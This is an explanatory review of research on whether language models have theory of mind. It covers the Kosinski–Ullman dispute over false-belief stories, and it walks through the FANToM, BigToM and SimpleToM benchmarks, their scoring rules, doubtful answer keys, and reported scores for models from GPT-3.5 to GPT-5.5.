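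Within weeks, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, changed a few details in two of the stories, and GPT-3.5 got them wrong. The story again provides the facts, such as what is in a bag or where a cat is, but some of Ullman's versions also rely on general knowledge, for example that people can see through clear plastic.

### Forty new stories

The models had probably read the Sally-Anne story during training, so research assistants who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote forty new stories. Twenty have the same plot as Sally-Anne, which psychologists call unexpected transfer. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The other twenty are unexpected-contents tasks, a format from the 1980s in which a container's label doesn't match its contents. In Kosinski's main example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never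 seen the bag and can't see inside it, and she reads the label.

The model then had to complete three sentences, each in a fresh session. One was in effect a FACT question about what Sam sees when she opens the bag. The other two were MIND questions. One mentioned the belief openly ("She believes that the bag is full of"). In the other, Sam is delighted with her find because she loves eating something that the model had to name. Kosinski included this indirect version because he worried that mentioning a belief might hint that it was wrong. He also ran every story with the two words swapped, and counted a task as solved only if all six answers were right.

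The first version of GPT-3 and an open model called Bloom solved about 40 per cent of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of children aged three and a half. A January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70 per cent, like six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 reached the level of seven-year-olds.

Kosinski also tried to rule out simpler explanations. When he shuffled the words of the cat story 10,000 times, GPT-3.5 solved only 11 per cent of the jumbled versions, so it wasn't just counting words. He also fed it the story one sentence at a time, with an added episode in which Mark moves the cat while John watches. After Mark's move, the probability the model gave to John looking in the basket fell from 80 to 10 per cent. The probability rose again when John returned the cat to the basket, and stayed high when Mark moved the cat again in John's absence. This is hard to explain with a rule like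 "people look where they last put things". It is probably the best evidence in the 2023 version, although it comes from a single story.

None of the forty tasks had a true-belief control, so a system could get a perfect score by assuming that people in such stories are always wrong. That assumption does badly on ToMi's MIND questions, more than half of which are about true beliefs. This may partly explain why GPT-4 scored 95 per cent on Kosinski's test and 59 per cent on the MIND questions.

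### Sixteen answers for one point

Kosinski closed the gap in the version that *PNAS* published, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), by adding three true-belief controls to each false-belief story. In the controls for the cat story, John watches the move, or Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back. Each of the four stories also had a reversed version, making eight stories with one FACT and one MIND question each. A model had to answer all sixteen questions correctly to earn credit for the task. Someone guessing between two words would do this about once in 65,000 attempts.

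GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 60 per cent when Kosinski revised the false-belief stories on the reviewers' advice, and then to 20 per cent when he added the controls. That put GPT-3.5, the model that started the dispute, below the average three-year-old. GPT-4's score fell from 95 to 75 per cent, and Kosinski now compared the model to six-year-olds. GPT-4 did better on the container stories (90 per cent) than on the Sally-Anne plot (60 per cent).

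These scores are easy to misread because a model has to answer all sixteen questions in a task correctly to get one point. If errors were independent, a model that answered 90 per cent of the individual questions correctly would solve only about 20 per cent of the tasks, and it would need to answer 98 per cent correctly to solve 75 per cent. Real errors cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 was usually wrong about John. The comparison with children is also rather loose, since six-year-olds aren't held to the same scoring rule.

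### The see-through bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took the popcorn story and the cat story and altered each in four ways. After each change, the character either knows the truth or no longer has a reason to be wrong in the expected way. He then gave them to GPT-3.5, using Kosinski's own setup. The simplest change was to the bag:

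| | Kosinski's story | Ullman's version |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | popcorn | popcorn |
| Label | "chocolate" | "chocolate" |
| Can Sam see inside? | no | yes, the bag is transparent |
| What does Sam do? | finds the bag and reads the label | finds the bag and reads the label |
| What does Sam believe is in it? | chocolate | popcorn |
| GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" | 99% | 95% |

In the original, Sam's only evidence is the "chocolate" label, so she believes it. In the altered version, she can see the popcorn in the bag, so she will conclude that the label is wrong. The bag contains popcorn in both versions, so the answer to the FACT question stays the same, but the answer to the MIND question changes from "chocolate" to "popcorn." GPT-3.5's answers hardly changed.

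Here are all eight changes, with the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer. When Sam can't read, she has no reason to believe the bag contains chocolate, though the right answer isn't necessarily popcorn.

| Change | Prompt with "believes" or "thinks" | Indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
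| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark tells John he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer in fifteen of the sixteen cells. The exception was the transparent bag with the indirect prompt, where it favoured popcorn, the correct answer. Ullman at first reported a failure there too, but later found that an accidental double space in his prompt had changed the model's answer about what Sam loved eating.

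In every row, the wrong answer was more likely when the prompt contained "believes" or "thinks". So Kosinski had been right to worry about mentioning beliefs, and the 2024 version tests for them only indirectly. For example, Sam now phones a friend to say what she has found.

The altered cat stories have a problem that the altered bag stories don't. They all keep the original sentence about John not knowing what happened in the room while he was away. That sentence was harmless in Kosinski's version, but it nearly contradicts the rest of the story when Mark phones John and John believes him. In the version with glass containers, it makes the wrong answer seem more plausible.

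### How much one failure should count

Ullman thought his eight altered stories should outweigh Kosinski's forty tasks. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, but fails on 213 × 261. It would be silly to average these and report 99 per cent success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that the machine has memorised some answers and never learned how to multiply. Similarly, a machine that works out what Sam believes from what she has seen should still answer correctly when the bag is transparent.

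Kosinski answered that Ullman had hand-picked his examples. He compared tasks that a model fails to white swans and tasks that it solves to black swans. Finding a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones, or show how common each kind is.

If Kosinski is claiming only that a model can sometimes work out a false belief, failures elsewhere don't matter much. But the claim that theory of mind has emerged suggests a general ability, which should handle the altered stories. Ullman's way of counting is better for that claim, provided that the model fails because it has trouble reasoning about minds. It could fail for another reason, just as plenty of adults who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

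Kosinski's stronger reply on this last point was that GPT-3.5 may have failed on the transparent bag because it didn't understand transparency, which would be a gap in its knowledge of the physical world rather than of minds. Similarly, underprivileged children once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this explanation and several others. They started with fourteen stories about transparent containers and added one missing step at a time to see which one helped. They ran each version of each story twenty times.

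| What they changed | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She then looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She then looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She then looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4's 20 per cent is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, so it was systematically choosing the answer that matched the label. Explaining transparency made no difference, but stating that the character recognised the contents when she looked at them helped. GPT-4 therefore seems to have trouble inferring that someone who looks at something knows what it is, which is one of the most basic inferences about minds.

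This weakens Kosinski's defence, at least for GPT-4. Pi and colleagues still concluded that the model was doing more than matching patterns, because it could disregard the label once the story supplied the missing step. That is reasonable, but stating that she recognises what is inside nearly gives away the answer. Even with this help, GPT-3.5 scored only 54 per cent.

Another objection to Ullman is that people may fail his stories too. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave similar variants to 757 people and to GPT models. The models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but the people also failed half of the alterations. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people and models had followed the familiar script or had overlooked a physical detail such as transparency.

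Ullman's argument assumed that these changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. This is apparently false for half of the changes, so failing those can't show that a model lacks a theory of mind. Failing the ones that people handle easily can still count against a model. It would have been better to test people first and base the argument only on the changes they handled easily.

### Bigger samples

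We also can't measure how often models fail from eight hand-made stories. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes across Kosinski's stories and added true-belief versions, making 183 questions in total. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him.) Accuracy fell on the altered stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8 per cent of the questions about transparent containers right, so Ullman had not just picked an unlucky example.

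Some researchers attribute models' success on Kosinski's tests to shortcuts. Kosinski's new stories have new characters and objects, but many follow the same template. In one, a bottle is full of beer, the label says "wine", and Mark has never seen it before. In another, a hard drive contains audio files, the label says "video files", and a newly hired engineer has never seen it before. A model that knows this template can fill in the word on the label without working out what Mark or the engineer believes. Kosinski's shuffled stories can't rule this out, because shuffling the words also destroys the template.

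The study covered fifteen models and six kinds of test, and the results varied widely. One model got 96 per cent on a set of questions about triangles and a circle that behave like people. On a set about social blunders, the best model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. Models tended to do better on older tests. Shapira and colleagues suggested that this was because researchers make harder tests as models improve, but older tests have also had more time to end up in the training data.

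Templates can be useful if the stories come in well-matched pairs. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to fill in templates for BigToM, a set of 5,000 test items from 2023. In one story, Noor is a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The two versions differ only in whether Noor sees the swap, so a system that always assumes a mistake gets exactly one right. The items also test different inferences, such as from what Noor saw to what she believes, or from what she does to what she must have believed. GPT-4 followed the human pattern, though less reliably, while the other models struggled. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) lists this among the results in favour of theory of mind in language models. The pairing makes it better evidence than the 2023 scores.

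Strachan and colleagues made the most thorough comparison with people at the time, with 1,907 participants across their experiments. People, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B all got nearly everything right on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, so the standard test is almost useless for telling them apart. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and a set of stories about misdirection and other complicated motives, while LLaMA2 did worse than people on all three. GPT-4 could therefore answer a wide range of questions about minds as well as people do, even though it failed some tests involving transparent containers.

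### How far word statistics go

Because language models learn from text, researchers can also use them to study how much of the human ability can be learned from text alone. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models whose weights are publicly available. They used twelve stories with the Sally-Anne plot, each in sixteen versions. The versions differ in whether the character sees the object being moved, whether the last sentence mentions what the character thinks or only where the character looks, and the order in which the story mentions the two places. They compared the models with 613 people, who each completed one story.

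Only 14 of the 41 models gave significantly different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. The models' average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, barely above guessing. The best models scored 74.5 per cent, and people scored 82.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, although the best model had 13 billion parameters and the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family did worse.

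To see how much word statistics explain, Trott and colleagues tried to predict people's answers from each model's probabilities. They then added whether the character had seen the move. This improved the prediction for all 41 models, which shouldn't have happened if people were relying only on the patterns the models had learned. The best model's probabilities accounted for about a quarter of the variation between stories in how people answered.

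Text alone can teach a model some sensitivity to what a character knows, but these models hadn't learned enough to account for what people do. They were small compared with the leading commercial models, so the result is better read as a minimum for what can be learned from text. It also doesn't rule out that people use word statistics, and on one point Trott and colleagues found that they might.

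### False beliefs where there are none

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 17 models and looked at true and false beliefs separately. Larger models were better at false beliefs but worse at true ones. They increasingly showed the reverse of the reality default, saying the character would go to the old place even when she had watched the object being moved.

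Much of this depended on the question. The table shows how often OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, named the old place. It covers three sizes of the model, tested after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The percentages are calculated from accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report. A good model would have a high number in the third column and a low one in the fourth.

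| Model size | Wording | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 |

The 13-billion-parameter model scores 94 per cent on false beliefs when the question contains "thinks", but it answers nearly the same way when the character has seen everything. With "goes to get", it scores only 54 per cent on false beliefs but is much better at telling the two situations apart. Anyone who tested only false beliefs would wrongly conclude that the "thinks" question better brings out the model's ability. The smallest model in the table shows the opposite pattern.

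The word "thinks" has this effect for a sensible reason. If I say that Mary thinks the shop is open, you will probably suspect that it's closed, or at least that I'm not sure, because otherwise I would have said she knows it's open. So in ordinary text, "thinks" often comes with a wrong or doubtful belief, and a model can learn this association. People seem to have learned it too. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also made people more likely to attribute false beliefs, by an amount well within the range of the models. Word statistics could in principle explain this whole effect in people. But the gap between false and true beliefs is far larger in models than in people.

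Across the 17 models, further training to follow instructions weakened the effect of the wording. Training for reasoning made it stronger, which fits with the poor scores of OpenAI's early reasoning models on ToMi's true-belief questions.

Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, asked models about the character who moves the object and so always knows where it is. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's answers about this character still changed depending on whether the other character had seen the move and whether the question contained "thinks". GPT-3.5 made the same kind of mistake about Mark and the cat, so the mistake is not limited to Ullman's story.

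*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that when a model attributes false beliefs where there are none, it is a sign that developers explicitly trained it on theory-of-mind tasks. The OLMo 2 results make this doubtful. The model's training data is public, Kouwenhoven and colleagues confirmed that their test passages weren't in it, and the effect of "thinks" had already appeared during pre-training. Ordinary text is apparently enough to produce the error, though it may well include many stories like Sally-Anne. Pang and colleagues also suggested using tasks with a completely different structure, not just new names and objects. This would help whether the error comes from explicit training or from ordinary text.

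A model can also get a high score by assuming too often that people don't know things. In one test used by Strachan and colleagues, someone makes a social blunder. For example, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The model is asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and in this test the right answer is always no. LLaMA2 did better than people, and GPT-4 did worse, usually because it answered that the story didn't give enough information. But when the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. The original test had ranked the two models in the wrong order. Further experiments that varied how likely the speaker was to know indicated that LLaMA2's success was illusory and may have come from a bias towards saying that people don't know things.

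### Giving the same answers or working them out the same way

Kosinski had argued that if models pass these tests, we must either accept that they have theory of mind or admit that the tests don't measure it. Ullman thought there was a third option, that a false-belief test could be good for children, whose minds we have other reasons to think work like ours, and still be poor for language models. How we should respond to words depends partly on what we know about how they were produced. For example, we can reasonably ignore "have a nice day" from a recorded message, even though ignoring a person who says it would be rude.

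Two years later, Hu and colleagues (Ullman among them) used this distinction to explain why the studies disagree. When researchers claim that a model "has" theory of mind, they may mean that it gives the answers people give, or that it works them out the way people do. Some mean, more specifically, that the model has a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions and uses it to infer beliefs and desires from actions. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a dot on its forehead shows that it recognises itself by touching its own head rather than the reflection. But this wouldn't show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

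Kosinski's scores and the results from Strachan and colleagues mainly show whether models give the same answers as people. So does BigToM, although its pairs rule out some of the crudest ways of reaching those answers. By this standard, GPT-4 was already close to people on many tests by 2024, and the 41 smaller models fell short. Hu and colleagues put Ullman's stories and the work on shortcuts in a different group, because these are meant to show that models don't reach the answers as people do.

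I think that second group needs a little more care, because these studies also record only answers. A failure on the transparent bag is evidence about how a model works only if people, reasoning in their own way, would get it right, so the human failures matter a great deal to the dispute. Over-attribution complicates both sides' arguments for the same reason. The very lopsided scores suggest that models don't work things out as people do, but people and models share the effect of the word "thinks".

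Hu and colleagues accept that altered stories can test general reasoning as well as theory of mind. They also warn that companies may train new models on the test items that earlier models failed, so that scores improve while the method stays the same. Ullman had declined to publish a generator for his variations partly for this reason.

Looking inside a model is a more direct way to find out how it reaches an answer. Sahin and colleagues found that parts of one model that respond to false beliefs also respond to out-of-date photographs, which involve no one's beliefs. Some older autistic children, by contrast, pass the photograph task but fail Sally-Anne. This suggests that the model and people reach their answers differently, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has some mechanism specifically for beliefs.

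## FANToM: who knows what in a conversation

Kosinski and Ullman both tested models on stories. Kim (2023), in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, pointed out that a story can give the answer away with a remark such as "Carlos did not see this." People seldom say such things in conversation, so everyone has to remember who was there when something came up. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) therefore built the test in *FANToM* out of conversations. One of these colleagues, Maarten Sap, had partly blamed GPT-3's failures on the lack of dialogue in its training text.

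### Linda's dog

In FANToM's main example, Linda, David, Sally and Kailey are chatting. Kailey leaves to get a coffee, and the others carry on talking about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. After she comes back, nobody mentions the breed again.

Kim and colleagues start with a FACT question about something that came up in the conversation, such as "What breed is Linda's dog?" The model can look up the answer because it gets the whole transcript, and anyone who was present when it came up would know it too. The researchers then turn this question into three kinds of MIND question.

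| Kind | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know the breed |
| Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |

For the answerability question, the model has to find the breed and then work out who heard about it. The information-access question states the breed, so only the second step remains. Each kind of question comes in two formats. The model answers the belief question in its own words or chooses between two options. For the other two kinds, it lists names or says yes or no for each person.

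The wrong option in the belief question is that Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever. Kim and colleagues wrote the wrong options to share more words with the transcript than the right ones do, so a model that copies the most relevant sentence will fail. InstructGPT, a model from the GPT-3 family, was among the better models on the FACT questions but chose the right belief only 17.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

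Kailey doesn't know something, rather than believing something false. Evidence from children and chimpanzees suggests that ignorance should be easier to understand than a false belief. In other conversations, the absent person does form a false belief. In one, Anna explains while Gina is away that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina returns in time to hear Anna praise upbeat music, so according to the answer key, Gina thinks Anna motivated herself with songs.

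Language models wrote the 256 conversations, using a list of 64 excuses for leaving, such as an expiring parking meter or a pet that needs attention. Whenever someone joined, GPT-4 identified what that person had missed and wrote FACT questions about it. FANToM has about 10,000 questions in total.

### Every answer right

Kim and colleagues report a score for each kind of question, but they put more weight on a strict score called "All". A model gets credit under this score only if it correctly answers every question in a set about the same piece of information: the multiple-choice belief question, both list questions and all the yes-or-no questions. With four people in the conversation, that requires eleven correct answers.

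Their reason is that all these questions depend on who heard the information. If a model says that Kailey doesn't know the breed but then lists her among the people who do, its first answer can hardly have come from keeping track of what she heard. They call this kind of partial success "illusory theory of mind."

| 2023 results (per cent) | Belief, multiple choice | Answerability, list | Information access, list | All |
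|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 53.7 |

GPT-4's 12.3 was the best result for any model without special prompting or training. The June 2023 version got this score when given only the relevant part of each conversation, and 4.5 when given the full conversation. Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google, was trained on some of FANToM's topics and tested on others. It matched people on the multiple-choice question but failed nearly half the sets.

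In 2024 Kim and colleagues published results for newer models, along with a control task in which nobody had missed anything, so the correct answer is to list everyone.

| Information access, list (per cent correct) | Someone missed it | Nobody missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.8 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.4 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 90.8 |
| A rule that always names everyone | 0 | 100 |

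Claude 3 Opus performed almost the same as the rule in the last row. Yet it chose the right belief 79.2 per cent of the time, more often than the 2023 GPT-4 did without step-by-step prompting. On most sets it must have picked the option in which the absent person lacks the information but given a wrong list of the people who have it, so "illusory" seems a fair description of its theory of mind.

The word fits GPT-4 less well. The "All" score treats getting one answer in eleven wrong the same as getting them all wrong. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 got everything right about a single character 53.2 per cent of the time. That is still poor, but it suggests that GPT-4 often keeps track of one person and loses track of the group.

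### The 2026 rerun

In 2026 Lukas Frei ran the test again on 174 of its 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. The models still did worse at listing people than at choosing between two beliefs, while human test-takers had done about equally well at both.

The rise from 12.3 to 67.4 is too large to be explained by chance in sampling, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Frei replaced the original grading software, which matched strings of text, with a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano. The new grader may accept correct answers that the old one would have rejected for their wording. The 174 sets also preserve FANToM's mix of accessible and inaccessible information, so they probably include some of the easier controls. On "All", GPT-4o had scored 2.0 on the main task and 45.5 on the controls. Since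 current models usually reason before they answer, GPT-4's step-by-step score of 26.6 may be the fairer starting point.

The human score of 87.5 is also uncertain. Eleven computer science students answered 32 sets, with one student per set, and got 28 completely right. With so few sets, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the low seventies to the mid-nineties. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant after the lists, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake. GPT-5.5 probably still trails people on this test, but the gap could be much smaller than twenty points.

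Much of the improvement may come from fewer slips. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models cope better with changes to the wording or the task. They think this is because the models find the correct solution more reliably, not because they have a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds. A strict score magnifies such gains, as it did with Kosinski's sixteen-question tasks.

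Other results from 2026 look much higher because they report ordinary accuracy. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) measures accuracy over 1,086 separate items, and Wizwand's *Theory of Mind on FANToM*, a page that collects published scores, lists GPT-5.4 at 90 per cent. *OSCToM* (2026) reports 76 per cent for its 8-billion-parameter model and compares this with 0.2 per cent in an earlier paper. But Wizwand also lists an ordinary Llama model of the same size at 66 per cent, so most of the difference probably comes from the scoring method.

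Some newer models have also been trained on the test. Kim and colleagues ask people to use FANToM only for evaluation, but *Socio-Foundation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the datasets used to train a model that simulates individual people. Such training can bring a model up to the human level on one kind of question while it still fails many complete sets, as happened with Flan-T5-XL.

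### Too much credit and too little

Frei describes two recurring errors. The first is to treat an absent person as having all the information the model has. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador and how it changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins afterwards and tells a different story. Claude Opus 4.8 still treated Nathaniel as knowing about Josue's experience, apparently because Josue had shared it with the group. This is the same reality default as in the basket-and-box tests.

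Jeon and Lee's prompt, which includes a question about what the character did and didn't know, considerably reduces this error in older models. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on FANToM's false-belief questions from 10.8 to 58.1 per cent. With an alternative method, in which the model deletes everything the character missed and answers from what remains, the score was only 27.0 per cent. Jeon and Lee suspect that the deletion step causes errors, because the model has to write the edited version in a strict format and may remove the wrong events.

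The second error is to require explicit proof that someone has taken something in. Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are discussing support networks when Tatianna joins them and explains how she used her difficulties to help others. Jada exclaims that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash hears her, but GPT-5.5 required a more explicit statement before concluding what Cash believed. Frei thinks the exclamation should have been enough. In the list questions, this error leads models to leave out people who know.

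Correcting one of the two errors can make the other worse. In 2023 the models' lists more often included people who had missed the information than left out people who had heard it. When Kim and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the first error became rarer, but for most models the second became more common. OpenAI's early reasoning models had a similar problem with ToMi's true-belief questions. Frei now finds a fairly persistent tendency to name too few people, though without a count of each error it is hard to say which is more common.

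### When the answer key is in doubt

Some of the models' answers may have been wrongly marked as errors. In another of Frei's examples, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present, and then Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she doesn't know about it, because she wasn't there. The model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

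The model's answer is at least as good as the key's. The question is about Collin's belief, and if he thinks he is talking to Elena, he will expect her to remember what he said. The key is based only on what Nina heard and doesn't account for whom Collin takes her to be. After a reader raised this problem, Frei agreed that the two readings compete and suggested that such tests may need to evaluate a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

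Collin presumably got the name wrong because the language model that wrote the conversation did. The model was told that the character it was bringing in was coming back, which can cause confusion even when nobody gets a name wrong. In a sample conversation in the FANToM paper, Alec says he is back although he hasn't appeared before, and a reader could reasonably wonder what he had already heard.

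Kim and colleagues had workers verify the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions, and removed the roughly 8.6 per cent of sets that the workers marked as wrong. Collin's case shows that at least one doubtful set survived. Under the "All" score, a single wrong answer in the key is enough to fail a model that gets everything else right.

An earlier audit of GPT-4 suggests how much this can matter, although it used ToMi rather than FANToM. Two researchers gave 350 ToMi questions to GPT-4, read its reasoning for the 68 answers that disagreed with the answer key, and judged that GPT-4 was right in 27 of them. Leaving out those 27 questions raised its accuracy from 80.6 to 87.3 per cent. This correction could only raise GPT-4's score, because the researchers hadn't checked for questions where GPT-4 and the key agreed on a wrong answer. They also took twenty questions that they agreed GPT-4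 had got wrong and asked each one ten more times. It was right 48 per cent of the time, so many of its remaining errors were closer to random mistakes than to a consistent misunderstanding.

Applying the audit's proportion to FANToM and dismissing 40 per cent of GPT-5.5's failures would be a mistake. The students' results give a better, though rough, limit on how many failures are due to faulty answers in the key. The students disagreed with the key on 4 of their 32 sets, or 12.5 per cent, and some of those disagreements were probably their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 failed 32.6 per cent of the sets. Unless the students often made the same mistakes as the key, faulty answers in the key probably account for less than half of GPT-5.5's failures.

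## SimpleToM and EAST: using a belief after stating it

In FANToM, a model has to work out that Kailey doesn't know the breed of Linda's dog, but it never has to use that answer. People usually care what someone knows because it affects what that person will do and how to deal with them. A model could answer every question about Kailey correctly and still write her a message that makes sense only to someone who heard the whole conversation. Two newer tests can reveal this kind of failure. In SimpleToM, a model has to predict and judge what an uninformed person does, and in EAST it has to choose its own action based on what a partner knows.

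### Mary buys the chips

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories. One sentence states a fact that the main character has no way of knowing, and the other describes what the character is doing. For example, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model, which has been told about the mould, then answers three questions.

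| | Question | Right answer | Answer if Mary knew what the reader knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? | no | yes |
| Behaviour | Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? | pay | report |
| Judgement | She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? | yes | no |

"Where will Sally look?" is also a question about behaviour, but Sally-Anne stories state who left the room and when. Gu and colleagues avoided words such as "see" and "notice" in their stories, so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories about ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden faults and cheating that nobody witnessed. Three people checked each story, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three approved.

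The first results came out in 2024, and newer models added later brought the total to 21. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The last four models in this selection are reasoning models.

| Model (per cent correct) | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
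| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Subtracting a model's score for predicting what the person will do from its score for judging what the person knows gives a minimum for how often its two answers conflict. In at least 46 per cent of the stories, GPT-4o answered that the person didn't know about the problem but predicted that the person would act as if they did. For GPT-5, the figure is at least 34 per cent.

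On judgement, most models did far worse than guessing. A few small models scored around 50 per cent, presumably because they were guessing, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 10 per cent. A model that is wrong that often must be following some rule, most likely the reality default. Under that rule, Mary shouldn't have bought the chips because they were mouldy, whether or not she knew. In stories about health products, models did well on behaviour but still badly on judgement. They would predict that an athlete who didn't know a recovery cream contained a banned substance would buy it, and then label the purchase unreasonable.

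The high awareness scores are less impressive than they look, because nobody in SimpleToM knows about the problem and a model that always answers "no" would score 100 per cent. Gu and colleagues deliberately left out true-belief controls, such as a version in which Mary opens the can and looks inside. The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, scored 91.8 per cent on awareness, while the three-billion-parameter version scored 62.1. A habit of answering "no" would explain this better than a deeper understanding of what Mary knows. The stronger models are probably not just answering "no" by habit, since GPT-4 also did fairly well on BigToM's matched pairs.

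The full judgement question states that Mary paid for the chips and did not report the mould, which may suggest that she noticed the mould and ignored it. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and no score rose above 30 per cent, but all four rewordings they print still mention the action she didn't take. People seem to cope with the wording, since their scores on a sample of 150 questions were fairly even across the three kinds of question.

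### Reminding a model of its own answer

In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it reasoned that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would worry about safety, and gave the same answer. Yet when they asked directly whether the neighbour knew about the snake, GPT-4o correctly answered no.

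Gu and colleagues tried several ways to get models to use this knowledge. Each cell shows the behaviour score, then the judgement score.

| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminder of the model's own answer about awareness | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
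| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| The reminder and the instruction about awareness | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

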